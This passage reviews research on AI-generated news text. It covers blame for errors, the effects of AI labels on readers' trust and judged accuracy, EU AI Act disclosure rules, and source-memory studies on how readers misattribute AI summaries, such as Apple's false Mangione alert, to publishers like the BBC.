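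Even experts who look carefully may follow a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The result makes it hard to argue that experts reliably catch errors in what they approve, although rating an image differs from editing a letter and the suggestions were wrong unusually often.

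The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* to describe how the nearest human can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A doctor who has to approve a hundred AI-drafted messages in an hour could be in this position. The hospital that set the pace would then deserve part of the blame, even though only the doctor's name is on the message.

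Journalists interviewed for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) disagreed about how much responsibility individual employees bear for AI-generated content. One described a colleague who had to leave her post after an AI-generated image appeared in a news report. The journalist pitied her because she had been busy and stressed, but thought her departure was right because "we own our stories". Another held management responsible unless an employee had been negligent or had ignored the approval procedure, adding that management cannot hire thousands of people to check AI text.

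People who sign AI text also have a reason to hide how they wrote it. According to *What Makes Creation Human* (2026), they take the full blame for errors but share the credit for good work with the AI. Mentioning the AI would then lose them credit without sparing them any blame. In two experiments with 126 people, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) found that although writers felt that the text belonged to the AI, they often did not name it as an author, which left their readers with no one else to hold responsible.

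It is usually fair to blame the signer, but others are often responsible too. The surgeon who sent the hair-washing advice is responsible for it because he read it and knew he would have said something else. If his hospital had required him to sign 50 such drafts in a few minutes, it would share the responsibility. OpenAI's share would depend on whether the advice was wrong or only different from his own.

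## What an AI label changes when readers see it

An AI label under a BBC alert could change who readers think wrote the line, how accurate they judge it, what they think about the issue, and how much they trust the BBC. In experiments, people who noticed a label nearly always believed it, and they often judged the text slightly less accurate as a result. Researchers have found little evidence that labels make a text less persuasive. The effect on trust in the outlet varies with the label's wording and timing.

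### Who readers think wrote the text

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A language model had written every message, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had generated the message and others that a human policy expert had written it. They told a third group nothing about the author.

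Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. In the group without a label, only 31% thought that AI had written the message, while 39% credited a human and the rest were unsure. The human label was false, but 89.3% of those who saw it believed it. People seem to accept most authorship labels, which is a reason to expect them to accept a BBC icon as well.

An AI label can affect only the readers who notice it, and some don't. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues told 40 people to read a notice about AI at the top of each article before continuing. Six later said they had missed or skipped it in at least one session. In *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), Merle, Schneider and Krueger asked 500 Americans which of three AI labels they had just seen, and 53 got it wrong. Both teams excluded these people, so their results describe attentive readers.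 Someone glancing at a lock screen is probably more likely to miss a label than a paid participant is.

### How accurate they judge it

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines in the style of Facebook posts, half of them true. Each story had a human-written headline and one by ChatGPT, and each participant saw one of the two. In some groups, ChatGPT's headlines carried the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence".

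The AI label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.21 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Participants who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points above false ones, so whether a headline was true affected ratings much more than the label did. The label lowered ratings by similar amounts for true and false headlines, and for human-written headlines that the researchers had wrongly labelled as AI-generated. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than human-written ones, so the label roughly cancelled the advantage from ChatGPT's wording.

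Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a comparable effect among 3,861 people from a panel recruited at randomly chosen British addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to people whether or not they work. For half of them, it ended with "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range.

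The label had a much smaller effect on participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The estimates imply a drop of about 0.08 points for them, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. Part of the effect may therefore come from unfamiliarity with AI, and could shrink as people get used to it. When the survey ran in mid-2024, about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

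Gallegos and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in judged accuracy between messages with and without the AI label. In *Equally Credible?*, Ptaszek and Metzger (2026) report that people judged news articles roughly equally credible whether the label named an AI or a human as the author, although they slightly preferred social media posts with a human label.

In the Chinese study *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) asked 433 people to rate the credibility of eight posts about health and food, four of them false. Some posts carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". On a five-point scale, the notice lowered ratings of true posts by about 0.2 points and raised ratings of false ones by about 0.7. Participants rated true posts roughly 0.8 points above false ones without the notice, but about the same with it.

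Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice made false claims seem objective, because people think of machines as unbiased, but made true explanations seem cold. The word "detected" may also have led readers to assume that a platform which had checked a post for AI had checked its facts too. The experiment used only four false posts, and the other experiments did not produce a similar result, so this is weak evidence that labels generally make false claims more credible. It is still a reason not to assume that labels are harmless.

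### What they think about the issue

A reader can doubt an article and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues' messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average increase differed by only 0.1 points between people who saw the AI label and those who saw no label. Allowing for chance, the label could have reduced the increase by at most about 1.7 points, or less than a fifth.

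Older participants were an exception, since they responded less to a message with the AI label than to one with the human label. But the human label was false, and in everyday use the alternative to an AI label is no label. The comparison with unlabelled messages is therefore a better guide to what a labelling rule would do.

Wang and colleagues also found that the label made no significant difference to support for a universal basic income, although it slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about it. The result on support is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone read an article and the researchers asked about support only afterwards. They therefore could not tell whether the article had persuaded anybody, and if it had not, there was no persuasion for the label to reduce.

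These findings matter more for a chatbot's answer about a political dispute than for a one-line alert. The Mangione summary made a false claim but no argument, so readers' judgments of accuracy are a better guide to what a label might have done there.

### How much they trust the outlet

Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, asked 1,483 Americans to read one of three AI-generated news articles from an invented outlet called Intelligent Press. Some saw a notice above the article that the outlet had used AI to generate it. These readers rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 among those who saw no notice, but both groups judged the article about equally accurate and fair.

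The notice lowered trust mainly among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work. It did not raise trust among people who distrusted the news, as it might have if they preferred a machine's judgement to a journalist's. Listing the articles the AI had drawn on largely removed the loss of trust. This supports the case for better links, at least where the screen has room for them.

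Explaining in more detail how an outlet used AI does not necessarily increase readers' trust. Prajod and colleagues compared articles without a notice to articles with either one line or a short paragraph about the AI's role. The paragraph also stated that a human had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants trusted articles with the one-line notice about as much as those without one. With the paragraph, they trusted lifestyle articles less but political ones about the same. Participants said they would subscribe to the outlet in 50% of sessions without a notice, 44% with one line and 28% with a paragraph.

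Only 34 people remained in the analysis, and 18 of them saw the paragraph-length notice. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so boredom or practice could have caused some of the change. About two-thirds said they preferred the detailed notice. Many of the others wanted a short notice that they could open for more information.

The notices led participants to check sources more often. Participants could spend a token to see which news organisation's article the text was based on. They did this for 31% of articles without a notice, 42% with a one-line notice and 46% with a paragraph-long notice. In interviews, they mentioned curiosity about the topic more often than distrust, so a label may encourage checking mainly when people already care about a story.

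The timing of disclosure can also matter. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) reports preliminary results from an experiment with 997 people. Naming an AI in the byline from the start, alone or with a human, made no significant difference to credibility. When people learned only later that an outlet had concealed its use of AI, they found both the article and its source less credible. These results support early disclosure, although part of the drop in credibility may come from the concealment rather than the delay.

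In all of this research on outlets, the notices were about AI that the outlet itself had used or appeared to have used. But Apple, not the BBC, generated the Mangione summary. A label that made this clear might protect the BBC, because readers would know whom to blame. A vaguer label could harm it if readers concluded that the BBC had let a machine write its alerts. None of the label experiments described here compared these two kinds of label.

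A wider loss of trust seems less likely, at least from brief exposure. Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels did not change trust in the news generally or make people more likely to believe nearby unlabelled headlines. Wang and colleagues found no increase in concern about online misinformation.

### Why the results conflict

Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. Gallegos and colleagues recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in support on a 100-point scale. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the average effect on accuracy and sharing ratings combined was 2.66 percentage points. An effect that small could exist in both studies but reach statistical significance in only one.

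The texts also differed. A headline gives readers little to judge apart from who wrote it, while the policy messages contained evidence and reasoning that readers could find convincing whoever had written them. This difference fits the theories of quick judgement, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also used a full article and still found a drop.

Wording probably matters more. "Expert AI model" tells people that AI wrote the text and also gives them a reason to trust it. For their second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi kept the label the same but varied the explanation of what it meant:

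| What participants learned about the label | Effect on ratings, compared with no label |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Significantly lower |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its style | No significant change |
| A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No significant change |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Significantly lower |

People who got no explanation of the label responded much like those told that AI did everything. They seem to have assumed that no human was involved. For a BBC alert, this assumption would be half right, since journalists wrote the original headlines but nobody checked the summary.

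Merle and colleagues varied the wording of the label. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the credibility of a short fashion story at 5.03 when it was labeled "AI-influenced", 4.41 for "AI-assisted" and 3.85 for "AI-generated". The gap between the first and last is far larger than any drop in credibility or judged accuracy that the other experiments found after adding a label. A footnote explained all three terms, which may have drawn attention to the contrast. Labeling a summary "AI-influenced" would mislead readers if a model wrote it by itself, though an outlet could be tempted to use that label because it is the most flattering.

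Softer wording does not always prevent a loss of trust. In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) conducted a study with 683 participants to test notices about specific tasks that AI had done for a news story. All the notices made the news seem less trustworthy, though by different amounts. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* similarly reports that the use of AI seemed to matter more to people than any explanation of it.

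Seeing labelled and unlabelled text together may also strengthen the effect. Altay and Gilardi cite an earlier experiment in which an AI label lowered the judged accuracy of human-written headlines by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 when they saw both AI and human labels. Readers may make the same comparison on a phone that mixes labelled summaries with ordinary alerts.

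### General doubt and telling true from false

Readers learn from an AI label who wrote a summary but not whether it is true, so they have the same reason to doubt every labeled summary. To reject only the false ones, they need other information, such as knowledge of the subject or the original article.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose readers see 100 AI summaries, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. Without a label, they believe 70% of the true summaries and 50% of the false ones. A label lowers both figures by 10 percentage points.

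| Invented example | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| True summaries believed | 56 of 80 (70%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| False summaries believed | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Gap between the two percentages | 20 points | 20 points |
| Summaries judged correctly | 66 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

With the label, readers believe two fewer false summaries, as intended, but also eight fewer true ones. The gap between how often they believe true and false summaries stays at 20 points, so they are no better at telling them apart. Because most summaries are true, readers make more mistakes overall. The label is worthwhile only if believing a false summary does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a true one.

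Altay and Gilardi's experiment comes closest to this pattern, since the label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts. Lin and Zhang's result is worse, because the gap between ratings of true and false content disappeared. Most of the other experiments cannot show whether a label helps readers tell true text from false, because the researchers did not compare the two. Wang and colleagues, for example, showed that a label lowers judged accuracy, but not whether it helps readers spot errors.

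Some readers doubt selectively. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, gave 99 Polish students one of three AI-generated conversations about exercise and mental health. Students who more readily admitted that their own views on health might be wrong found the two pseudoscientific conversations less credible, but not the accurate one. The study had 33 students per conversation and did not test a label, so it cannot show how to produce this kind of judgement. It does illustrate what a successful label would have to do, which is to make readers doubt false text without making them doubt accurate text.

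An AI label could help indirectly if it led people to open the source, as Prajod and colleagues' results suggest it sometimes might. Another option is to warn people only about text known to be wrong. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, a "False" label on false headlines lowered their ratings by 9.33 percentage points, over three times the effect of the AI label, and did not significantly affect ratings of the true headlines beside them.

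Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found a similar tendency with misleading AI-generated images. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated". But someone has to find an error before labeling it, and Apple's phones generated the false summaries without anyone reading them first.

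### Labels beside a publisher's name

Most of the experiments left out the situation that worries the BBC, in which readers see a trusted name and an AI label together.

| Study | Name shown with the text | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | None | AI label or no label | Judged accuracy fell |
| Gallegos and colleagues | None | AI label, human label or no label | No significant change |
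| Lin and Zhang | None | AI label or no label | True posts lost credibility and false posts gained it |
| Wang and colleagues | Page designed to look like BBC News | AI label or no label | Judged accuracy fell, support did not change |
| Toff and Simon | Invented outlet | AI label or no label | Trust in the outlet fell, judged accuracy did not |
| Prajod and colleagues | Invented outlet | No notice, one line or a paragraph | Trust in lifestyle articles fell with a paragraph |
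| Merle and colleagues | Reuters or a marketing company's blog | Three AI labels | "AI-generated" text was least credible |

Of these, only Merle and colleagues named a real news organisation. Their participants rated Reuters as more credible than the blog, by 5.21 to 4.61 on a seven-point scale, and the wording of the label made no significant difference to this. But on average, they did not find the story itself significantly more credible under Reuters' name. A respected name may therefore improve people's opinion of the source without making them believe the text more.

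That is only weak evidence about what happens with a false news alert. The story was about a clothing trend, which few people would have had reason to doubt, and there was no false version. Every participant saw some kind of AI label, so the researchers could not measure the effect of adding one. Reuters was also not clearly better liked than the marketing company. Before reading, participants rated their attitude to Reuters at 62 out of 100 and to the marketing company at 64.

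Wang and colleagues used a BBC layout, which is closer to a familiar source, but they did not compare it with any other layout. It remains unknown whether a label weakens the effect of the BBC's name or readers see the name and pay little attention to the label.

### What EU law requires

The European Union now requires some AI labels. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* describes Article 50 of the AI Act as four obligations. One covers systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, and two others matter for generated text.

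Under Article 50(2), companies that provide generative AI systems must mark their output, including text, in a form that software can read but readers may never see. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that uses AI to generate text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. This disclosure is the closest to the labels in the experiments.

The duty to disclose AI use does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The BBC, for example, could publish an AI draft without a label if one of its journalists had checked it and the BBC took responsibility for it. An unchecked AI summary would not qualify, even if human editors had approved the article it summarised.

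The exception fits the finding that readers do not penalise AI text when they know a journalist was in charge. If organisations follow the rule, labels should appear mainly on text that no human has checked, and the common assumption that "AI-generated" means fully automated would be correct more often. But readers who don't know about the exception may assume that unlabelled text involved no AI.

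Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of the Article 50 duties unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Of those duties, only machine-readable marking got extra time. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, while newer systems must include them from the start, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that companies need not mark content that was already in circulation before August. The European Commission has also issued guidelines and a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply.

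How the disclosure duty applies to a notification is less clear. Google shows its rewritten headlines to many people, which looks like publishing. An iPhone writes a summary for its owner alone, so Apple could argue it has published nothing. Even where the duty applies, Article 50 requires disclosure that AI generated the text, but not that the publisher named beside it neither wrote nor approved it. A line such as "Generated by AI" under the BBC's icon could therefore meet the requirement and still leave readers thinking the BBC had used the AI.

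## How readers remember who said something

A reader who knew at the time that Apple's software had written the Mangione summary may still remember it weeks later as a BBC report. Whether this happens depends on how much the reader remembers and how they fill in what they have forgotten.

### Working out a source

*Source monitoring* is the mental process by which people work out where a remembered statement came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out what is still the dominant account of it in *Source Monitoring*. Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, that a memory typically has no label identifying its source. People instead compare the memory's details with what they expect from each possible source. These details may include a voice, a colour, a place, a feeling or a trace of the effort of thinking something up. In an example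 from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio and not on television.

People also draw on what they know about the sources. If a remembered claim has a left-wing slant, for example, they may conclude that it came from a left-wing newspaper. Most of these judgements are quick. People can check them more slowly, for instance by remembering that the friend they "saw" at a party was out of town that day, but they usually do so only when a mistake would have serious consequences. Few people would take that trouble over a news item that comes up in conversation.

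According to Johnson and Mitchell, people misremember sources more often when the possible sources are similar, when they were distracted while taking in the information, and when they have to answer quickly. All three conditions are common with news alerts. The BBC's own alerts and Apple's summaries of them appear in the same place under the same icon, so memories of the two are much alike. Older adults have more trouble than students telling sources apart, especially similar ones.

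Correct and mistaken attributions come from the same process, so a false memory of a BBC report can feel like a real one. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, review brain-imaging studies that support this. In one, true and false memories of where something had appeared activated the same brain region, and false memories activated it more strongly when people were confident of them. People can also attach details from a real event to their memory of a related one, and a regular BBC reader has seen hundreds of genuine alerts that could supply such details.

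Some of these mistakes would happen without AI. In a 1973 experiment by Johnson, Bransford and a colleague, people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and often remembered hearing that he had broken it. Similarly, someone could read an accurate headline about Luke Littler's semi-final win and remember reading that he had won the title. To find out how much AI summaries add to false memories, researchers would need a comparison group that read the BBC's own words.

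Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, doubt that source monitoring fully explains how people tell remembered fact from fiction. Memories of the two are similar in vividness and detail, yet people rarely mistake events in a Harry Potter novel for news. They therefore propose that people also store a link between a memory and the idea of fiction, somewhat like a tag. Readers might form a similar link between a claim and the idea of an AI mistake. That is easiest to imagine for the Mangione line, which many people know only from articles about Apple's error. Most AI errors get no news coverage, and readers who don't know that a claim was a mistake have no reason to remember it as one.

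### Advertising labels after ten minutes

Bell and colleagues measured how quickly people forget a label. In their first experiment, 122 students in Düsseldorf read 80 claims about invented brands. Half the claims were plausible, such as "Glucose tablets from Delklate performed very well in a standardized comparative test", and half were implausible, such as "Only the cornflakes from the brand Auve make breakfast irresistible".

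Each claim was labeled either "Advertisement" on a red background or "Foundation for Brand Testing" on a blue one. The researchers had invented the foundation but described it to participants as a renowned, independent institute. They assigned the labels at random, so plausible claims were no more likely to come from the institute than implausible ones. Participants rated each claim's credibility based on its content and source, which gave them a reason to read the label. They did not know that a memory test would follow.

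For about the next ten minutes, participants memorised and typed out strings of digits. Then they saw the 80 claims again without labels, mixed with 80 new ones. They rated the credibility of each claim and said whether they had seen it before. If they thought they had, they also said whether it came from an advertisement or from the institute.

The second experiment, with 111 students and 78 claims, followed the same steps, but a third of the claims had no label. Participants could answer that a claim's source had not been given.

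Participants remembered the claims well. Bell and colleagues estimated the chance of recognising one at .74 to .83. The table shows their estimates of the chance that someone who recognised a claim also remembered its source.

| Label on the claim | Plausible claims, first experiment | Implausible claims, first experiment | Plausible claims, second experiment | Implausible claims, second experiment |
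|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | .32 | .02 | .08 | .08 |
| Foundation for Brand Testing | .37 | .32 | .24 | .14 |
| No label | – | – | .04 | .00 |

The estimates range from .02 to .37 in the first experiment and from .00 to .24 in the second, so even in the best case participants were more likely to have forgotten the source than to remember it. The .02 estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of .12, and the true value could plausibly be as high as .25. Even that would be poor memory for a label that participants had used to judge the claim less than an hour before.

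The estimate was higher for the institute's label than for the advertising label in all four comparisons, although the difference was significant in only two. Bell and colleagues think that people remember the sources that help them most in judging what they read. They cite an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which "Hans" always told the truth, "Paul" always lied and "Fritz" told the truth half the time. People remembered which statements came from Hans or Paul better than which came from Fritz, whose name didn't help them decide what to believe. When people distrust most of what they read, a trustworthy source is useful because it is an exception. If readers treat alerts in the same way, they may remember the BBC's name for longer than the line about Apple Intelligence, which appears under both true and false summaries.

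### Remembering and guessing

A participant who correctly says "advertisement" may have remembered the label or guessed. Bell and colleagues separated memory from guessing with an established statistical model, a simplified version of Johnson and colleagues' framework in which a person either remembers the source or does not.

Take a claim that had the advertising label and that the participant recognises. With probability *d*, the participant remembers the label and answers "advertisement". With probability 1 − *d*, they have forgotten it and must guess. They then guess "advertisement" with probability *a* and the institute with probability 1 − *a*. A participant can credit an advertisement to the institute only by forgetting the label and then guessing wrong, so the chance of this is

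(1 − *d*)(1 − *a*).

Suppose *d* is .32, the estimate for plausible advertisements in the first experiment. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that people who have forgotten the label guess "advertisement" 30% of the time for a plausible claim and 60% of the time for an implausible one.

- For the plausible claim, the chance of crediting the institute is .68 × .70, or about .48.
- For the implausible claim, it is .68 × .40, or about .27.

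The label and the memory of it are equally good in both cases, and only the guess differs. Guessing matters more when memory is poorer. With *d* at .08, as in the second experiment, the same guessing rates would give about .64 and .37 if there were still only two sources.

Using .32 for both kinds of claim isolates the effect of guessing, but participants in the first experiment seem to have remembered the label less often on implausible advertisements. If we use the estimate of .02 for those, the chance of crediting the institute with an implausible claim rises from .27 to .39. That is still below the .48 for plausible claims, but the difference is small enough that other guessing rates could reverse it.

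The direction of the guesses does not depend on these invented rates. In both experiments, participants who had forgotten the source were significantly more likely to guess "advertisement" for implausible claims than for plausible ones. Participants' actual answers, which combine memory and guessing, followed the same pattern, even though the researchers had assigned the labels at random and plausibility was therefore no clue to the source.

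### Plausible errors and the publisher's name

If readers of AI summaries guess in the same way, they are more likely to credit a publisher with plausible errors than with implausible ones. This is an inference from advertising to news, and none of the experiments described here tested it. A reader who has forgotten Apple's label has little reason to doubt that the BBC reported that Littler had won the darts final. If the same reader had read that Littler had won Wimbledon, they would probably have suspected a mistake and might have thought the software had made it.

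This would make better models less likely to solve the problem. If improvements mainly remove absurd errors, readers will see fewer errors in total but credit a larger share of the remaining ones to the publisher.

Whether readers believe a claim also influences their guess about its source. Bell and colleagues describe two experiments by Fragale and Heath (2004). In one, people read urban myths about contaminated food, some of them several times, which tends to make a claim more believable. They were more likely to attribute the repeated myths to *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, than to the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. In the other, people read about a murder and learned that conclusive DNA evidence linked one suspect to it. They later tended to attribute statements against that suspect to a serious newspaper.

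A reader who believes a false alert may therefore be more likely to remember it as the BBC's, and may then keep believing it because of the BBC's name. Once a correction tells readers that Mangione did not shoot himself, the claim no longer sounds like something the BBC would report, and they may be less likely to guess that it came from the BBC. Readers who never hear that the alert was wrong would then be the most likely to credit it to the BBC.

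In the experiment, each product claim had a single source, so anyone who credited an advertisement to the institute was mistaken about what had been on the screen. The iPhone notification with the Mangione summary, however, did show the BBC's icon above the text, along with Apple's label. A reader who remembers the icon but has forgotten the label does not need to guess the source, because they remember only the BBC. The calculation above may therefore understate the risk to publishers.

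The first experiment may also overstate the problem, because participants had to choose between two sources. In conversation, people can say they read something somewhere, which does not harm the BBC. Readers' guesses about a claim's source also depend on what they think of AI. Participants guessed "advertisement" for unlikely claims because they expect advertisers to exaggerate. Someone who believes AI is more accurate than journalists would have no reason to attribute an unlikely claim to it.

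### The trusted label lost its advantage

Participants rated the credibility of the claims twice, first with the labels and then, after the digit task, without them. The table gives the average ratings of plausible claims on the scale from −3 to +3.

| Experiment and label | With the label | Later, without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: Advertisement | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| First: Foundation for Brand Testing | 1.37 | 0.91 | −0.46 |
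| Second: Advertisement | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 |
| Second: No label | 0.83 | 0.65 | −0.18 |
| Second: Foundation for Brand Testing | 1.20 | 0.72 | −0.48 |

In the first experiment, the gap in ratings between the institute's claims and the advertisements' claims shrank from 0.71 to 0.27, almost entirely because ratings of the institute's claims fell. In the second, the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.09 for the same reason. The gaps for implausible claims started smaller and also shrank.

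Participants lost the extra belief that a respected name had given to a claim. The ratings do not support the idea that they forgot the warning and began to believe the advertisements, as in the sleeper effect. Ratings generally fell between the two occasions, so an unchanged rating for advertisements could hide a small relative gain. In the second experiment, ratings for advertisements fell slightly less than those for unlabelled claims, by 0.08 compared with 0.18, but the researchers did not report a test of that difference.

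The word "Advertisement" had little effect to begin with. Participants in the second experiment rated advertisements and unlabelled claims about equally, and only the institute's label made a difference. Perhaps they took any unlabelled claim about a brand for advertising. People do not usually make such an assumption about text under the BBC's icon, so an AI label could change their minds more.

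If credibility transfer works like the institute's label, the BBC's name would increase readers' belief in a false summary most when they read it, and less once they had forgotten the name. Forgetting would therefore reduce one of the three harms. But if a reader later guessed that the claim came from the BBC, the name could influence them again, whether or not they remembered the alert.

An earlier experiment by Law, described in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020), suggests that remembering a source affects how much people believe its claims. Law showed people short marketing claims from a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, or an untrustworthy one, such as a television commercial. After 15 minutes, people judged the same claims, and some new ones, without seeing the sources. They judged claims from the trustworthy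 source to be truer only if they remembered the source. When they had forgotten the source, they rated claims from the untrustworthy source as truer than new claims, apparently because they had seen them before.

In their own experiments, Nadarevic and colleagues kept the source on the screen while people judged each statement. Repetition made statements seem truer, but people still gave credible sources more weight. Readers therefore use information about a source when they have it in front of them, which Bell's participants did not.

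### Facts and opinions

What a statement says can also affect how well people remember its source. Mirny and Spiller (2025), in *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts*, ran 13 experiments with a total of 7,510 online participants. They typically showed participants a series of invented people, each with a name, a photograph and four claims, two of them facts and two opinions. After answering some questions about themselves, participants matched the claims to the people. They matched opinions more accurately than facts.

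Mirny and Spiller think this is because opinions reveal more about the speaker. Someone who says that Stockholm is more beautiful than Copenhagen has told listeners something about their taste, whereas anyone might say that Stockholm is the capital of Sweden. Two experiments supported this explanation, one making some facts more revealing about the speaker and the other making some opinions less revealing. They also found no difference between facts and opinions in three other experiments, so the effect is not completely reliable. All the speakers were individual people, and readers may think differently about organisations.

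Most news alerts state facts that many outlets report on the same day. Nothing in "Luke Littler wins title" is specific to the BBC, so readers would probably have trouble remembering where they saw it and would often have to guess. They would then rely more on which source seems plausible.

Accurate memory can also preserve an error. Google's Gemini wrongly counted the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics. If Mirny and Spiller's finding applies to broadcasters, readers would remember SVT as the source unusually well, because the criticism seems to reveal its politics, and so they would keep a false belief about SVT.

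### One label on one text

Bell and colleagues gave people dozens of claims to read, which makes forgetting easy. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave each of 774 German adults only one short text, written by ChatGPT, about diets, supplements or snacks. For 383 of them, a note directly below the text named ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, as the author.

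Participants then rated the text and drafted a WhatsApp message telling a friend what they had learned. The researchers asked only after this whether the text had mentioned who wrote it. Of those who had seen the note, 41.5% said yes, and 135 (about 35%) correctly named ChatGPT or AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to get this right.

König and colleagues cannot tell how many of the others had forgotten the note and how many had never noticed it. The result for a publisher is the same either way, because most people could not say that AI had written a short, plainly labelled text minutes after reading it. Participants in Bell's experiments had to take the label into account when they rated each claim, but these readers could ignore it, as an iPhone owner can ignore Apple's label.

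Of the 569 people who wrote a usable message to a friend, 17 mentioned AI. König and colleagues give this as 3%, but roughly half the participants had seen no note about AI and had little reason to mention it. Even if all 17 had seen the note, only about 6% of the people shown it passed the information on. Some of the others may have remembered the note but thought it unimportant. Either way, their friends would have received the claim without the note, and so could not remember the note later.

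### People who write with AI

The longest delay in these studies comes from research on writers. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 adults in the United States and Britain to solve problems such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans. Each person produced 40 short ideas and then a sentence explaining each one. They had to use a chatbot and copy its text for half the ideas and half the sentences, and worked alone on the rest. As a result, some ideas came from the participant and their explanations from the chatbot, or the other way round.

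About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, along with 20 that they had not written. For each one they remembered working on, they had to say whether the idea and the sentence were their own or were produced with the chatbot's help. Fewer than a tenth had expected a memory test.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
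|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, they later claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. When the chatbot had written a sentence about a participant's idea, the participant credited the chatbot with the idea 36% of the time. Participants saw only the sentence in the test, and they seem to have made both mistakes by assuming that whoever wrote it had also had the idea.

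Zindulka and colleagues used a model similar to Bell's to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that people who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When people had forgotten the source, they tended to guess that the idea was their own and the sentence was the chatbot's. These estimates are much higher than Bell's, even though Zindulka's participants were tested after a far longer delay, presumably because people remember their own work better than a label on someone else's claim. More than half of the participants also said that they had used the style of the text as a clue, for instance whether it had British or American spelling.

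Participants were too sure of their answers. For ideas in the two mixed cases, they rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 on average, and were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. At the end, they overestimated by about 12% how many ideas they had attributed correctly, and by about 6% how many sentences.

The study is most relevant to people who publish text. A journalist who has to state whether AI helped with an article may misremember a week after writing it, particularly if the AI suggested the angle and the journalist wrote the words. An AI label based on the writer's memory could therefore be wrong.

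The study applies less directly to readers, who did not write the text and are choosing between the BBC and Apple rather than between themselves and a chatbot. They have no wish to claim the idea as their own, so the 62% does not apply to them. But they also lack the memory of effort that helps writers recognise their own work, so they probably remember less about the origin of someone else's one-line alert than these participants did about their own sentences.

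The difficulty with mixed authorship is more likely to carry over to summarised alerts, where the BBC supplied the story and Apple's software chose the words. In such mixed cases, Zindulka's participants often credited one author with both parts. A reader who does the same with an alert will probably choose the BBC, whose icon was beside the words.

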